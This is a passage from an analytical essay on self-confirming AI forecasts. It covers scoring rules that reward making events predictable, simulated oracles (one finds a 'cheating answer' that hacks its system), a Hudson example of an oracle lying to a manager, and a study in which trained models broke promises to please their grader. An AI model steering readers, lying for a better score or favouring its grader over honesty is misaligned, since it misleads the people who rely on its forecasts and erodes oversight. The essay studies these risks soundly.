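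For the undercutting donor, b = 1 and e = −1, so the formula for f becomes p − 1, which doesn't depend on d. The corrections never get smaller, so the forecast keeps falling until it reaches the end of the range. The rule in the proof is also a case of this formula, with b = 1 − k and e = k(z − d). In the unemployment example, the push is only 0.35 percentage points, but readers pass on 99% of every change, which multiplies the push by 100.

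More ordinary examples have a much smaller b. In the company model by Armstrong and O'Rorke, b is 0.6 and the push is 30% of the profit the company would have made with no forecast. Dividing 0.3 by 1 − b, which is 0.4, gives the 75% increase. In the earlier election example, b is 0.2 and the push is 0.4 points, so the correct forecast is only half a point from the result with no published forecast. When people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as Palacio-Vera's hermits do, b is negative and the correct forecast moves by less than the push.

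If b is more than 1, a self-confirming value still exists, but it is unstable, like the answer of 0.8 in Heitzig's startup example.

Real reactions don't follow straight lines, but a similar limit applies to curves. Suppose the slope of f is never steeper than some number L below 1, in either direction. The curve then has exactly one self-confirming value, p*. The distance from p* to d is at most the distance from f(p*) to f(d) plus the distance from f(d) to d. The first of these is at most L times the distance from p* to d, so

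|p* − d| ≤ |f(d) − d| / (1 − L).

The numerator is the error the oracle would make if it announced d and ignored its own influence. If that error is 1 and L is 0.5, the correct forecast is within 2 of the unannounced outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar condition for developers who repeatedly retrain a forecasting program on data it has influenced. If the influence is weak enough and the measure of error is well behaved, retraining settles on a single version of the program.

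### When readers have little influence

Another limit requires no assumption about slopes and allows for jumps. If no answer can move the outcome by more than m from d, where it would otherwise have been, then f(p) is within m of d for every p. A self-confirming p equals f(p), so it is also within m of d.

This limit can rule out values in the table. With b = 0.99, the value of 200 is self-confirming only if people can push the outcome from 100 to 200. If they can move it by at most 5 units, the correct forecast is 105, however eager they are. The limit m is zero for Halley's comet and £1,000,000 for the donor, who controls the whole gift and is prepared to let a prediction determine its size.

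Determining m is the difficult part. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a similar quantity for digital platforms. A firm's performative power is the most it could alter the behaviour of its platform's users, on average, by changing its predictions. A firm with little performative power can't gain much by steering people and does about as well by learning from existing data.

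In this model, a monopoly has the most power, and it has more if it can tailor its predictions to individuals. Competition reduces that power, and two firms with interchangeable services are enough to eliminate it. This result may not carry over to oracles. If two companies train their oracles on much the same data, both may give the same forecast, and people will have more reason to believe it because the oracles agree.

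Performative power also offers less protection than m would. It is an average, so an answer that ruins one reader in a thousand may hardly affect it. And as Hardt and colleagues explain, measuring the effect of any particular change gives only a lower bound, since an untried change might have a larger effect. Anyone relying on m for safety needs an upper bound.

### Harm that the number doesn't show

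The limits above apply only to the quantity the oracle predicts. An announcement can have many other effects, and the condition f(p) = p does not restrict them.

Suppose that 80% of a school's pupils will pass an exam whatever anyone forecasts. The oracle predicts 80%, and the teachers conclude that the weakest fifth are bound to fail and stop teaching them. Exactly 80% pass, but the pupils who failed have lost months of lessons. The forecast led to this harm without being self-fulfilling. It would have been just as accurate if nobody had read it, so m is zero.

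The coded profit forecast is a more extreme case. The profit is good for the owner, but the superintelligence that earns it is dangerous. If an oracle has more freedom of wording, the harm can be unrelated to the quantity it predicts. It could give the correct date of the comet's return, which nobody can influence, in a letter that also persuades its reader to do something dreadful.

A bad value can also be less bad than it looks. When the donor gives the charity nothing, they still have £1,000,000 and may give it to somebody else.

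### Bad scores

A separate machine-learning result about arbitrarily bad predictions is easy to confuse with Armstrong's. Machine-learning researchers call a forecasting program stable if no other version would do better on the data that its own use produces, and optimal if it scores best of all versions after accounting for each version's influence on the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that under certain assumptions a stable program is nearly optimal. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that the only stable program can be the worst one available, by an arbitrarily large margin.

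In a simple version of their example, a program announces a number x, and the outcome is then 0.75x. The program's loss, which it should minimize, is x²/2 minus x times the outcome. For any fixed outcome, the best announcement is the outcome itself, so the only stable announcement is 0, with a loss of 0. Announcing 100 leads to an outcome of 75 and a loss of 5,000 − 7,500 = −2,500, which is far better. If the developers start at 100 and keep retraining the program on the latest outcome, it announces 75, then about 56, and eventually 0, with its loss getting worse at every step.

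This is less worrying for oracles than it sounds, because the loss in the example rewards the program for causing large outcomes as well as for being accurate. The loss equals half the squared error minus half the square of the outcome. If the developers used squared error alone, 0 would be both the stable announcement and the best one.

Perdomo gives an example in which squared error is enough. The chance of an event is 0.01 above the announced probability when the announcement is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. As in the bank rescue example, a forecaster can pass coarse tests by choosing at random between two neighbouring numbers, here 0.5 and one just above it. But these forecasts don't help predict when the event will happen. Their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Always announcing 0 or always announcing 1 would reduce it to 0.01.

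The score improves because the forecast makes the event almost certain or almost impossible. If the event is a war, announcing a probability of 1 leads to war 99% of the time and announcing 0 leads to war 1% of the time, and both earn the same score. An oracle that gives forecasts near 0.5 scores poorly, but at least it isn't steering events towards whatever is easiest to predict.

### How likely is this in practice?

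One commenter disliked the phrase "can be arbitrarily bad" because any scenario can be arbitrarily bad. This is a fair complaint about likelihood, since the claim is only that a suitable reaction function exists, and writing one down takes a line of algebra. Still, it follows that a perfect record of published forecasts doesn't show that an oracle has had little influence or done no harm. The likely gap between a correct forecast and the outcome without an announcement depends on the real values of b, e and m, and the donor story offers no evidence about those.

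Armstrong calls the donor very implausible. Large gifts usually come from careful decisions that involve several people and a definite purpose, and no donor can give more than they have. He allows that some real predictions do confirm themselves, notably in politics, but he thinks most of these cases could already have gone either way and the prediction had only a small influence. In practice, he expects the outcome after a prediction to be fairly close to the outcome without one.

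The formula mostly supports him, because readers have to pass on 99% of every change in a forecast to multiply a push by 100. Knife-edge cases are less reassuring, since a small nudge can decide between very different outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI system predicts the chance of a run on a bank. In their example,

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

No forecast is wrong by more than about eight percentage points. But forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-confirming, so the chance of a run could be 10% or 90%, depending on which forecast the newspaper prints.

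Armstrong makes an exception for answers that suggest a new course of action, as the forecast of a ten-million-dollar profit did. He also gives the example of asking for the value of the most undervalued share on a stock exchange, since people who learn the answer will rush to buy that share. We expect predictions to make little difference because we assume that people will keep choosing among the options they already had. An answer that reveals a new option can have a far larger effect than any earlier answer, so an estimate of m based on past forecasts may be much too low.

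He thinks the danger from such answers depends on how well they confirm themselves compared with ordinary ones, and on whether the system can explore widely enough to find them. He considers the first very hard to judge, because a tiny discrepancy among ordinary answers can move the self-confirming one a long way. In the formula, if b is 0.99, an error of 0.5 in estimating the push becomes an error of 50 in the self-confirming value.

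A commenter doubted that a simple predictor would ever find these answers, because a program that only continues a series of past results has no record of an unfamiliar strategy succeeding and so no basis for suggesting one. Armstrong had partly conceded this, writing that a predictor with a long history of standard stock market forecasts was unlikely to suddenly produce a highly manipulative one. He feared instead that the system would gradually learn which ordinary forecasts confirm themselves best, and so gain experience of influencing people. He expected it to become "quite standard" for the system to forecast zero profit and thereby lead owners to close their companies.

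A simple predictor can drift a long way without understanding its readers. Suppose the unannounced outcome is 100, the push is 1 and b is 0.99. A program that always announces the latest result will reach 150 after 69 rounds and about 163 after 100, and none of its forecasts will be wrong by more than 1. But it could not drift to the coded profit figure this way, because the neighbouring forecasts don't lead there step by step. A figure one penny higher spells SUPERINU, which gives the owner no reason to build anything.

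## Would a system trained to be accurate choose such answers?

Armstrong's argument assumed that an oracle rewarded for being right will settle on a self-confirming answer. To test that assumption, we can work out which answers earn the best score, and then whether training would produce a system that looks for them.

### How a score can reward influence

A common way to grade a probability forecast is the quadratic loss, also known as the Brier score. It is the square of the gap between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.9 therefore costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. If the actual chance is q, the expected loss from announcing p is

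q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

On the right-hand side, (p − q)² measures how wrong the forecast is, and q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is, from zero for a certainty to 0.25 for a coin toss. Astronomers can't change q by announcing the return of a comet, so they can reduce the loss only by being honest. When readers respond to a forecast, q becomes f(p), and the forecaster can also reduce the loss by making the event more predictable.

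When an answer is self-confirming, its error is zero and the remaining loss is p(1 − p). For the founder in Heitzig's example, the answers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 have losses of 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09. The answers 0.1 and 0.9 score better than 0.8 because they lead to more predictable worlds, and they score equally well even though she probably fails in one and probably succeeds in the other.

Announcing 0 or 1 scores better than any of the three, though. If the oracle announces 0, the startup has a 5% chance of success and the expected loss is 0.05. If it announces 1, the chance is 95% and the expected loss is again 0.05. An oracle that chose purely by this score would tell the founder that she was certain to fail or certain to succeed, and either forecast would be wrong by five percentage points.

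Other scoring rules break the tie in ways nobody intended. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 therefore receives an infinite penalty if it is wrong. On Heitzig's curve, the best answer under this rule is about 0.975, which leads to success 94% of the time. The best pessimistic answer, about 0.02, scores slightly worse, but only because of the curve's exact shape.

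A designer could also bias the choice deliberately by adding one point to the score whenever the event happens. This makes no difference for the comet, because the astronomers' forecast doesn't affect whether they get the point. For the founder, it makes 1 the best answer by a wide margin. Two scoring rules can therefore encourage honest comet forecasts equally well and still lead to different outcomes for a company.

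### Why the best-scoring answer is usually wrong

Suppose a forecast of 70% is self-confirming, and readers' reactions move the event's actual chance by a fifth of any change in the forecast. If the oracle announces 76.7% instead, the actual chance rises only to 71.3%, so the forecast is wrong by more than five points. But the event also becomes slightly more predictable, enough to lower the expected loss from 0.210 to 0.207. Near a self-confirming answer, the penalty for a small error grows with its square, while the gain in predictability grows in proportion to the error. A small enough exaggeration therefore lowers the expected loss, unless readers ignore small changes or the self-confirming answer is exactly 50%. If the actual chance moves by more than half of any change in the forecast, the best forecast is always 0% or 100%.

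Oesterheld and colleagues showed that this result extends beyond the quadratic loss to any smooth scoring rule that rewards honesty about events the prediction can't affect, such as the path of a comet. If the reaction function is drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the probability that the best-scoring answer is also self-confirming is zero, apart from answers at the very ends of the range.

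A betting analogy makes this less surprising. A scoring rule of this kind gives a forecaster the same incentives as a market that sells contracts at gradually rising prices, where each contract pays $1 if the event happens. An honest trader buys until the price matches the event's probability. Now suppose the trader already owns 50 contracts, and buying one more would lose a cent but impress onlookers enough to raise the probability by a tenth of a percentage point. That increase adds five cents to the value of the 50 contracts, so the trader keeps buying even after the price passes the event's probability.

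For a yes-or-no event, a different scoring rule can partly remove the incentive to give inaccurate answers. If the designers know a limit on how steeply readers respond, they can find a rule whose best-scoring answer is as close as they like to the actual chance. But the rule has to penalise an error near some probabilities exponentially more than the same error near others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half. An AI system trained with such a rule might forecast well only where the penalties are large. When several answers are self-confirming, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest of them.

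With three possible outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When influence is weak, the error is at least proportional to how steeply readers respond.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random reaction functions for questions with five possible outcomes, and searched for the announcement with the best quadratic score in each case. They abandoned 52 searches that took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the distance between the announced and actual probabilities averaged 0.10. The median was 0.076, and a quarter of the distances were above 0.138. (An oracle that overstates one outcome by seven percentage points and understates another by seven is about 0.10 out on this measure.)

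The simulated readers are unusually suggestible. The actual probabilities after the oracle announces one outcome as certain are unrelated to those after it announces another. The errors would probably be smaller with ordinary readers. For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic score, the error is at most half the share of a change in the forecast that readers pass on to the event's actual probability. If readers pass on 4% of a change, the error is at most two percentage points.

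Asking conditional questions does not generally solve the problem. An investor could ask how likely the startup is to succeed if it raises two million dollars, since the forecast would affect the company through the money it raises. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a correct forecast exists if the conditions account for all of the forecast's influence, but that the classical scoring rules still generally don't give a system an incentive to report it.

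*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example, from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, in which an oracle can expect a better score if it lies. In a version with invented projects, a manager can choose project A, which would succeed half the time, or project B, which would succeed a quarter of the time. If the oracle is honest, the manager chooses A, and the result is as hard to predict as a coin toss. If the oracle says that A would succeed only 20% of the time, the manager chooses B, which is easier to predict because it will probably fail. The oracle's expected logarithmic score improves from −0.69 to −0.56, and the lie isn't discovered because the manager never tries A.

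### Four simulated oracles

These results describe an oracle that compares possible answers by their scores, but not every oracle does this. Armstrong simulated four simple oracles that learn in different ways. Each turn, the oracle announces a number from −5 to 5, and the simulated world produces an outcome that depends partly on the announcement and partly on chance. The loss is the square of the difference between the announced number and the outcome.

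Two announcements, −2 and 4, are self-confirming on average. Outcomes vary much more after an announcement of 4, so its average loss is 16, compared with 1 for −2. An announcement of −2.5 has an even lower loss, 0.25, because the outcome that follows is fixed and always differs from it by 0.5. Armstrong also put a cheating answer, with a loss of zero, in a tiny range around 2.5. It represents an output that hacks the system or tricks a person.

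| Oracle | How it chooses | Where it settles | Average loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its influence | Announces the average of all past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 or 9 |
| 11 possible answers | Tries each whole number, then keeps the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| 101 possible answers | Tries each tenth, then keeps the best | 2.5, the cheating answer | 0 |
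| Graded only on erased turns | Announces the average outcome on those turns | 1 | 1, all of it chance |

The oracle with 101 answers found the cheat because its list went up in tenths and so included 2.5. The oracle with 11 answers searched in the same way but could announce only whole numbers, so it never tried 2.5. The unaware oracle did not compare announcements by their scores, and none of its 1,000 runs settled on the cheat. The last oracle's announcement was replaced with a zero on a randomly chosen tenth of the turns, and only those turns counted towards its score. Cheating couldn't help it, because the world never received its announcement on the turns that were scored.

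This result depends on where Armstrong put the cheat. If he had put it at 3, the oracle with 11 answers would have found it, and a list of 100 answers that left out 2.5 would have been safe. A short list makes it less likely that a cheating answer is available but doesn't rule one out. The simulation also let the oracle try each of its 101 answers about ten times and see what happened. A real oracle could rarely experiment this much, although a capable one might be able to predict the results without trying the answers.

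The unaware oracle had the worst results of the four, even though it never chose answers for their effect. Its loss was lower while it was still learning than after it had settled.

### What gradient descent rewards

Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent. After each example or batch of examples, the method treats the outcome as fixed and calculates how a tiny change to each of the system's internal numbers would have affected the loss. It then adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

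This matters if the outcome is really a response to the forecast. The slope of the expected quadratic loss is then

2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p)f′(p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The term 2(p − f(p)) pulls the forecast towards accuracy, and (1 − 2p)f′(p) is the payoff from influence. Gradient descent follows only the pull towards accuracy, because the outcome doesn't move in its calculation, and so it comes to rest where p = f(p). On Heitzig's curve it would settle on 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where it started, and would not go on to 0 or 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that repeated gradient descent reaches self-confirming answers under suitable conditions. They suggest that such a system could be safer, because it doesn't choose among those answers to serve any goal.

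In 2019, interstice made a similar point in reply to the story of the GPU plea. Suppose a system predicts that the EU will pass a law about potatoes, and the text turns out to say corn. Training only makes "corn" more likely next time. The plea is a bad guess at the next words, so training discourages it, no matter how easy it would be to predict the zeros that follow. Training also discourages any reasoning inside the system that leads to such a guess.

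Byrnes had made the same argument himself a few weeks earlier and agreed that training doesn't directly reward the plea, but he worried about side effects of habits that training does reward. To decide whether "a" or "an" comes after "I bought", a system has to consider the word after that. Similarly, a viewer who realises that a commercial break is starting can predict both the next frame and roughly what the next few minutes will look like. So a system trained only on the next word may still learn to look for a story that makes sense of a long stretch of text. If it also knows what AI systems are and how people use them, its story might include somebody watching its guesses. It could then choose the plea because the whole stretch, including the zeros, is so coherent.

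Choosing such answers requires the same mistake as the choice of hematite in the solar cell story, since the system counts easy consequences as evidence for a guess. Byrnes expected systems to avoid the mistake more often than chance, but saw no way to guarantee they always would. Another participant noted that a program that learns only to predict the next word from the words before it gains no information by looking ahead, though a program that fills gaps in the middle of a text might gain some.

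interstice is right about what training rewards, and Byrnes's reply shows only that training might fail to prevent an error. But the error isn't random. It always favours answers whose consequences are easy to predict, so a system that made it often would steer its readers without any reward for doing so.

The gradient argument also doesn't cover every way of learning from outcomes. In a later discussion, one participant imagined a program that changes itself at random until something works, making bigger changes the more wrong it has been. The participant was confident that this program would end up seeking self-confirming answers if its forecasts affected events. Such a program never calculates a gradient, so it has no step at which to treat the outcome as fixed.

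Reinforcement learning is closer than ordinary gradient descent on text to selecting answers for their effects. The system tries several responses, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely, whatever the reason for the reward. If developers published each forecast and rewarded it according to what then happened, the reward would include any accuracy the forecast gained by influencing its readers.

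### Reaching self-confirming answers without self-knowledge

Even an oracle that didn't know it was an oracle might give self-confirming answers. Maxwell at first thought that a prediction system would, by default, treat information about itself like any other information, and offered $100 to anyone who could clearly explain how this might go wrong, but later described several ways such a system could arrive at self-confirming answers.

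The system's model of the world may include a reliable predictor without identifying that predictor as the system itself. Suppose the system drafts a story about the future and revises it until the parts agree. The draft includes a machine whose forecasts always come true. If people's response to a forecast would make it wrong, the story contradicts itself, so the system changes the forecast and works out the new response until the two agree. Maxwell later conceded that the revisions wouldn't always reach agreement, because making one part of the story more plausible can make another part less so. A self-confirming story would still be among the most plausible.

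A system that tries to simulate itself can reach a self-confirming answer by running out of computing power. Its simulation contains a simulation, which contains another, until the innermost one crashes. The copy just outside predicts what people will do after a crash. The next copy predicts what they will do after reading that prediction, and each further layer brings the answer one step closer to confirming itself.

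Ordinary use may be enough to produce such answers. If people keep asking the same question, and the system's data include its last answer and their reaction to it, its answers can settle in the same way as the founder's monthly forecasts. The same could happen with two systems that have no information about themselves, if each one's data include the other's forecasts.

One commenter offered a small model in which a program comes to favor the more reliable of two self-fulfilling predictions without knowing that it influences the outcome. When the program predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens otherwise. When it predicts B, B always happens. The program assumes that its predictions have no effect and predicts each result as often as it has occurred. Suppose it begins by predicting A half the time. A then occurs 49.5% of the time, so the program predicts A slightly less often,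 which makes A rarer still. If its developers retrain it on the latest frequencies after each round, it predicts A only 18% of the time after 100 rounds, and eventually almost never.

This program has no information that B is easier to predict, and it would have moved towards B just as steadily if B had been a bank failure. Such drift doesn't always lead to the most predictable result. Most runs of Armstrong's unaware oracle ended at 4, where outcomes varied a great deal.

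### What past data can't show

Hudson and Treutlein consider an oracle trained only on historical records. The oracle's answers affected none of the recorded outcomes, so the records can't show what it will do when its answers have effects.

A consequence-blind program reports its estimate, while a consequence-aware one searches for the announcement with the lowest expected loss. Announcements can't change past events, so for those the search always ends at the honest estimate, and the two programs give the same answers and earn the same scores on every record. They differ only when someone like the founder asks a question. The consequence-aware program then tells her that success is either certain or impossible.

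The records also leave other possibilities open. A program might try to make its earlier forecasts come true whenever it had the chance, but it would never have that chance while training on past events.

Hudson and Treutlein suggest that training may favour honest reporting because it is simpler. Both programs have to estimate the probabilities, but the searching program needs extra calculations that bring no benefit in training. In the discussion with Maxwell, another participant used simplicity to argue that a system would come to recognise itself. If a system has learned to make predictions and has also learned about an AI system that makes them, it could save space by using the same machinery for both. Maxwell replied that training data usually contain no information about the system being trained. The two arguments from simplicity are compatible, since a system could know that it is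 an oracle and still report its honest estimates, but neither carries as much weight as a measurement would.

Hudson lists four ways in which a system could come to use its influence even if nobody deliberately trains it to do so:

- It may search for the prediction with the best expected score, because its developers designed it to search or because it learned to.
- Something other than gradient descent may select it. For example, customers might keep buying from whichever forecasting firm has the best record, including a firm whose exaggerations readers happen to make true.
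- It may learn only from history and then behave differently once it knows that it can affect the outcome.
- Developers may create powerful systems by some method that doesn't use gradients.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for Scientist AI that is meant to keep training from rewarding this kind of influence. The design requires "consequence-invariant" training, in which the system learns from a fixed set of data and no reward depends on what happens after people read its predictions. Developers also may not choose between saved versions of the system based on how their released predictions turned out. Developers would naturally pick the version with the best record, and this would reward influence even if the training method stayed the same.

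Under these conditions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system, provided that dangerous systems are rare at every level of accuracy and that training doesn't happen to concentrate on them. They argue for both assumptions but don't prove them for a working system. They also allow a later system's data to include records of what followed earlier predictions. This gives the later system no reward for steering, but over many generations it could create the same kind of loop that led Armstrong's unaware oracle to 4. Scientist AI has a defence that the unaware oracle lacked. It is designed to treat a released prediction as one of the causes of what follows.

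### How developers train forecasting systems now

In basic training, a language model guesses the next word of an existing document, so its guesses can't change the text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning to improve models at particular tasks, and several groups have done this for forecasting. The important difference between their methods is whether the events were already over when the model predicted them.

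| Work | Training questions | Reward | Outcomes already settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* | 10,000 from the prediction market Polymarket, plus 100,000 generated by software in a second experiment | Quadratic score | Yes |
| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) | About 50,000, plus 2,000 from the forecasting site Metaculus | Quadratic score, plus a bonus for correct answers to open-ended questions | Yes |
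| Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet* | 1,028 events from Polymarket, most with several forecast dates | Quadratic score | Yes |
| Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld* | 500 new questions a day | Quadratic score | No |

Training a model on questions that are already settled can make its forecasts more accurate. Turtel and colleagues reduced the average quadratic loss of a fairly small model from 0.215 to 0.190 on new questions. That was slightly better than OpenAI's much larger o1, although Polymarket's own prices did better, at 0.151. Ye and colleagues let their model search a news archive that hid everything published after the forecast date. Its loss fell from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale that also covers questions with several options. In both cases the events were over before the model made any forecast, so the reward could not depend on the forecast's influence.

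These systems can still give extreme forecasts for other reasons. Turtel and colleagues trained a model with a standard method that compares several forecasts for the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. This division weakens the penalty for a rare but very large error. The model put 39.3% of its forecasts in the top or bottom tenth of the range, many of them at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% when it was trained without the division. Ye and colleagues show mathematically that the division can distort the probabilities a model learns to report. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats extreme forecasts as a likely sign that a model is not searching and reasoning properly. An oracle that answers 0 or 1 may therefore be trying to steer its readers, or it may just be badly trained.

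FutureWorld comes closer to the worrying case, because it rewards forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. At eight each evening the system collects questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F. Small language models search the web and give probabilities. The following evening the system looks up the results, calculates the rewards and updates the models. Over five days, it discarded about 36% of the questions because it couldn't find their results. Accuracy generally improved over eight days of training.

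Han and colleagues describe storing the forecasts, and the training loop doesn't include publishing them, so without readers the predictions can't affect the outcome. If people did read them, the training method would still reduce the incentive to make events more predictable. The model answers each question four times, and each answer is rewarded relative to the others. All four are scored against the same outcome, so the q(1 − q) term in the expected loss is the same for each, and a more predictable event gives none of them an advantage. But if the developers published one of the four, it could still score better than the others by moving the outcome closer to its prediction.

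By showing the stored forecasts to customers, a company could turn this into training on outcomes that its system can influence. Developers also have good reason to prefer questions that are still open. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey, warns that a model may have already seen the answers to settled questions in its initial training, and recommends testing on questions that were unresolved during training. Open questions avoid this problem, but they also allow forecasts to influence the outcomes they are scored against.

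When a score rewards influence, models can learn manipulative behaviour, as some did in Hudson's experiments in a toy environment. A different scoring method could then remove this behaviour. None of the four forecasting projects in the table tested for anything similar, and their training methods gave them little reason to.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether larger models have a more general habit of doing what they believe their grader rewards, even when their users or developers want something else. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, one copy on each of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and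 in the other set the two preferences were swapped.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. For a late version of the model, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's beliefs about its grader therefore had a much larger effect after more training. Later versions also sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding evaluations, although the strength of the trend varied.

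The rewards in this study came from graders of the model's own work, and no forecast came true because somebody read it. But the result weakens the argument that training will favor honest reporting because it is simpler. That argument holds only if working out what earns the best score is wasted effort during training. On coding tasks, that effort can raise the score, and a model that learned the habit there might bring it to forecasting. If its developers then trained it on questions whose outcomes were already settled, its forecasts could look perfectly honest, because honest estimates earn the best score when nobody can change the outcome.

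## Do people change what they do because a machine has predicted it?

An answer can come true because people read it only if reading it changes what they do. The stories and formulas assume that it does. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested a version of this assumption with 1,305 people across four preregistered experiments.

Most of the experiments used a task based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Each participant sees two boxes, A and B, and can take either both or only Box B. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI system has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that the participant will take both. Participants know these rules and know that the contents of Box B are already fixed, but they don't know the prediction.

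| Choice | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Anyone who takes only Box B gives up a guaranteed dollar, because taking both boxes pays $1 more whether Box B holds $3 or nothing. Taking only Box B can still seem sensible to someone who thinks the AI is usually right, because people who do so would then usually find $3 in it, and people who take both would usually find it empty.

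For comparison, other participants in the first two studies faced the same payoffs but learned that a random device had filled Box B. The third study used imaginary situations instead of boxes.

| Study | People | Gave up the sure gain without a prediction | Gave it up when an AI had predicted their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boxes | 200 | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| 2. Boxes, no contact with the system | 601 in both versions | 15.3% | 45.0% |
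| 2. Boxes, after contact with the system | as above | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| 3. Imaginary situations | 303 | 10.6% | 26.7% |

Naito and Shirado combined the first two studies and found that the AI framing multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. The odds are the number of people who gave it up divided by the number who didn't. This figure averages two rather different results. The odds roughly doubled in the first study, where the framing led about 15 more people out of every hundred to give up the dollar, and more than quadrupled in the second, where it led about 28 more to do so.

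Participants in these studies chose before seeing the prediction, and the system gave them no advice, so no message persuaded them. There was also no real predictor. In the first study, the program "predicted" that everyone would take only Box B. In one version of the second, participants first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot instructed to build a psychological profile and finish by saying that it knew what they would do next. The chat made no clear difference, and the words "AI system" were enough to affect people's choices. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to knowing that a prediction exists, rather than a reaction function.

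### Why give up a dollar?

Suppose a participant thinks the AI is right with probability p and treats their own choice as evidence of what it predicted. Taking only Box B is then worth 3p dollars on average, and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars, so taking only Box B is better only if p is above two-thirds. In the second study, participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and at that level taking both is better by about 25 cents. People who took only Box B gave similar estimates to people who took both.

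Naito and Shirado conclude that believing in the AI's accuracy is not enough, and that people also differ in how closely they tie their own choice to the prediction. Some participants were probably confused. Naito and Shirado print six explanations from people who took only Box B in the second study. In three of them, the participant expected the AI to predict a cautious choice and so did the opposite. If they were right about the AI, Box B was empty and they got nothing. But confusion about AI in general doesn't explain the result, because participants who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire were more likely to give up the dollar.

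In one imaginary situation, a job applicant has interviewed at one company and must decide whether to accept an interview at another. The first company has already made its final decision, based on a prediction of whether the applicant would look elsewhere. Participants turned down sure gains like the second interview 26.7% of the time when an AI had made the prediction and 36.6% of the time when a human expert had. AI predictions therefore have no special influence here, and people seem to defer somewhat more to human experts. However, participants had nothing real at stake, and some may have doubted that the company's decision was final.

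### A fixed prediction that became more accurate

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds with the boxes and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. For half of them it always predicted "only Box B", and for the other half it always predicted "both". Although the AI never adapted, its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last.

The design almost guarantees a starting accuracy near 50%. If 45% of each group take only Box B, for example, the program is right about 45% of one group and 55% of the other, which averages about 50%. Accuracy rose because of the group for whom the program always predicted "both". By the last round, the share of that group taking only Box B had fallen to 30.6%, so the program was right about the other 69%. In the other group, it was still right only about half the time.

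Naito and Shirado consider this pattern consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, and they share Perdomo's worry that observers could mistake it for skill. But participants didn't need faith in AI to behave this way. A prediction of "both" left Box B empty in every round, so anyone who took only that box got nothing and could see that taking both would have paid a dollar. Participants' estimates of the program's accuracy hardly changed over the five rounds, which also suggests they were learning about the money rather than coming to trust the AI.

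The prediction came true because it changed the payoffs. Predictions can work this way outside the laboratory too. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a bank whose model predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the extra cost can cause the default. The borrower doesn't have to believe the prediction, or even know about it, because the bank acts on it.

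### How an accurate prognosis can harm patients

Doctors can also act on a prediction in a way that makes it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital uses a model that predicts six-month survival for patients with end-stage cancer from how fast their tumours are growing. It gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best prospects, to spare the others the side effects. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, but they are the patients it was helping, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

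Suppose, for example, that there are 100 patients of each kind and the hospital treats only those whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors when everyone has radiotherapy | 60 | 40 |
| Model's prediction, based on those records | 60% | 40% |
| Survivors once the hospital follows the model | 60 | 20 |

Twenty more patients die, but the model's score on a common test of accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' results are now further apart. The test pairs a patient who survived with one who died and measures how often the model gave the survivor the better chance, counting a tie as half.

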